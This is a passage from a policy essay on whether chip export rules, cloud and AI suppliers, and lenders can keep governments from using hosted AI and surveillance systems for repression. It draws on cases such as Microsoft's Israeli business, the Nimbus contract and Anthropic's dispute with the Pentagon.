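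Suppliers reacted quickly and sometimes went further than the rule required. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported on 26 November that third-party cloud companies were blocking all rentals to Chinese companies, although the rule permits small ones. Nvidia had reportedly told cloud providers earlier to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia can't take back chips it has sold, but cloud providers that want the next generation have a strong reason to comply.

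The bureau justifies the rule by the danger of better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, but does not list repression. A police force in Uganda or Serbia could rent any number of the same chips to identify protesters, because neither country is under a US arms embargo. Some of the embargoes, such as the one on Myanmar, were responses to repression, so the rule may keep computing power from a few abusive governments as a side effect.

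American officials had written a rights test for data centres before. It applied to data centres seeking pre-approved status and called for a credible plan to respect human rights, or a record of doing so. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still reproduced regulations containing the test in August 2026. It may no longer apply, because the same text was part of the framework of the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which the November rule rescinded.

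Even if officials kept such a test, compliance would be harder to check than ownership. A data centre can trace owners through company registers and count the chips a customer rents, but to learn whether the customer is searching for protesters, it would have to examine the customer's computing work. The November rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so data centres will have to find a way to verify that customers are using the chips for that purpose. The same method might also work for a rights test.

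### Suppliers that would rather keep the customer

A usage policy protects nobody if the supplier would rather keep the revenue than enforce it. Reporters, activists and its own employees pressed Microsoft, but it still kept most of its Israeli business. Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Nimbus, forbids the companies to restrict Israel's access as Microsoft did, according to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The ban applies even when Israel's use violates the companies' terms of service, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which summarised the *Guardian*'s account. Israeli officials had worried that campaigners or European courts might force the companies to stop serving Israel. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, and if the contract covers them, Amazon could not lawfully have restricted the unit's access.

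A supplier may also anger its own government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). After such a response at home, a company might well hesitate to enforce the same limit on a foreign police force that its government is courting.

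Export credit agencies already insure suppliers against war and default. They could also use public money to insure a supplier against the income it loses by closing a customer's account for a listed abuse. If a ministry pays $5 million a year and the policy covers two years of fees, a supplier that cuts the ministry off would recover $10 million. That might be enough to persuade a supplier with a single contract to cut off an abusive customer, but it would not be enough if the same government buys ten other products from the company.

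A legal duty works better because it leaves the company no choice. When the US government required it, Anthropic switched off its models within hours and cloud companies dropped Chinese customers within days. The exporter's government could also require companies to cut off service over rights abuses, but it would then have to apply the rule to allies. Judging by the record on conditional aid, it would often fail to do so.

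### Supervision by a foreign company

A supplier that did watch closely would be reading a foreign government's work, including patients' records, tax files and criminal investigations, some of them into foreign companies. Anthropic must now report malicious activity to the US government, so a ministry that uses its models has reason to wonder what other information might reach Washington. Citizens could lose privacy both to their own police and to a foreign company that they cannot sue. The dispute in Mauritius over who holds the camera recordings would be much more bitter if they were stored on a server in Virginia.

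Microsoft's method avoids part of this problem. Its reviewers relied on billing and storage records, where a reviewer can see a sudden need to store millions of hours of audio without listening to any calls. But reviewers can rarely tell from such records what the audio is, and Microsoft recognised the pattern only after reporters had told it where to look. In a country without a free press or leaks, Microsoft would probably have found nothing from billing records alone.

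A better arrangement might be for the hosted system to keep a log of searches that the police cannot edit and that a data protection commissioner in the recipient country can read. The commissioner could then ask the supplier to close an account. The supplier would never need to see the searches, and the government could not easily call the result foreign interference. The log's usefulness would depend on how independent the commissioner is.

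### Buyers who plan for a cut-off

After what happened to Anthropic's customers, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. If allies react this way, a government that means to misuse a system will be at least as wary. It can download an open model such as Qwen, run everything on its own servers or, if it has enough money, demand a contract like Israel's. A supplier that enforces its rules may therefore supervise the governments that least need it, while the others choose products that nobody can switch off.

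Local hosting is difficult, which limits this escape. The government needs chips, engineers and electricity, and it gives up any model that the developer offers only as a service. A poor interior ministry may have no staff who could run a large model, and it has much less bargaining power than Israel. Suppliers could also make the risk of a cutoff easier to accept by promising to end access only for listed abuses, after notice, with an appeal to an arbitrator. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June order, accepting that governments should be able to block unsafe models but through a transparent process set out in law. But a supplier's promise cannot bind its government, so it would do little to reassure a buyer who fears Washington more than Microsoft.

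Buyers can most easily escape a host's control with the technology that worries people most, face recognition. Running it on a city's cameras takes far less computing power than a large language model, and police forces routinely do so in their own command centres. Hosting matters more for large-scale work, such as storing, transcribing and searching millions of phone calls. Israel's Unit 8200 used the cloud for that kind of work, but even it appears to have found capacity elsewhere.

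### What a lender could borrow from the supplier

For a hosted service, the supplier's control could provide much of the enforcement that loans lack. In the leverage model, the lender's threat weakens as it pays out the money or the borrower repays it. A hosted service is as useful to the ministry in year fifteen as in year one, and the strength of the supplier's threat to withdraw it depends on how quickly the ministry can switch to another. The supplier can also act in stages, disabling a single function before it closes an account. The ministry would still be bound by the supplier's rules if it repaid the loan early.

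Monitoring is harder to supply. The supplier may be able to detect misuse but has good reasons not to look for it, and the best-documented detection came from journalists. A lender could address this with a loan agreement that funds a local auditor, names the prohibited uses, and obliges the supplier to act on the auditor's findings whatever the customer's contract says. The agreement should also suspend repayments if the supplier or its government cuts off the service for reasons unrelated to the ministry's conduct. Without such a term, a poor country that borrowed to buy a hosted model would have had to keep repaying the loan during a shutdown like the one in June 2026.

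Such terms would do little for camera networks like those in Kampala or Quito, because the equipment is in the buyer's country. A lender could instead require, before paying, that searches run on a hosted service that records each one. A police force that planned to search for protesters would have an obvious reason to refuse, and could do so if another lender were willing to finance the system.
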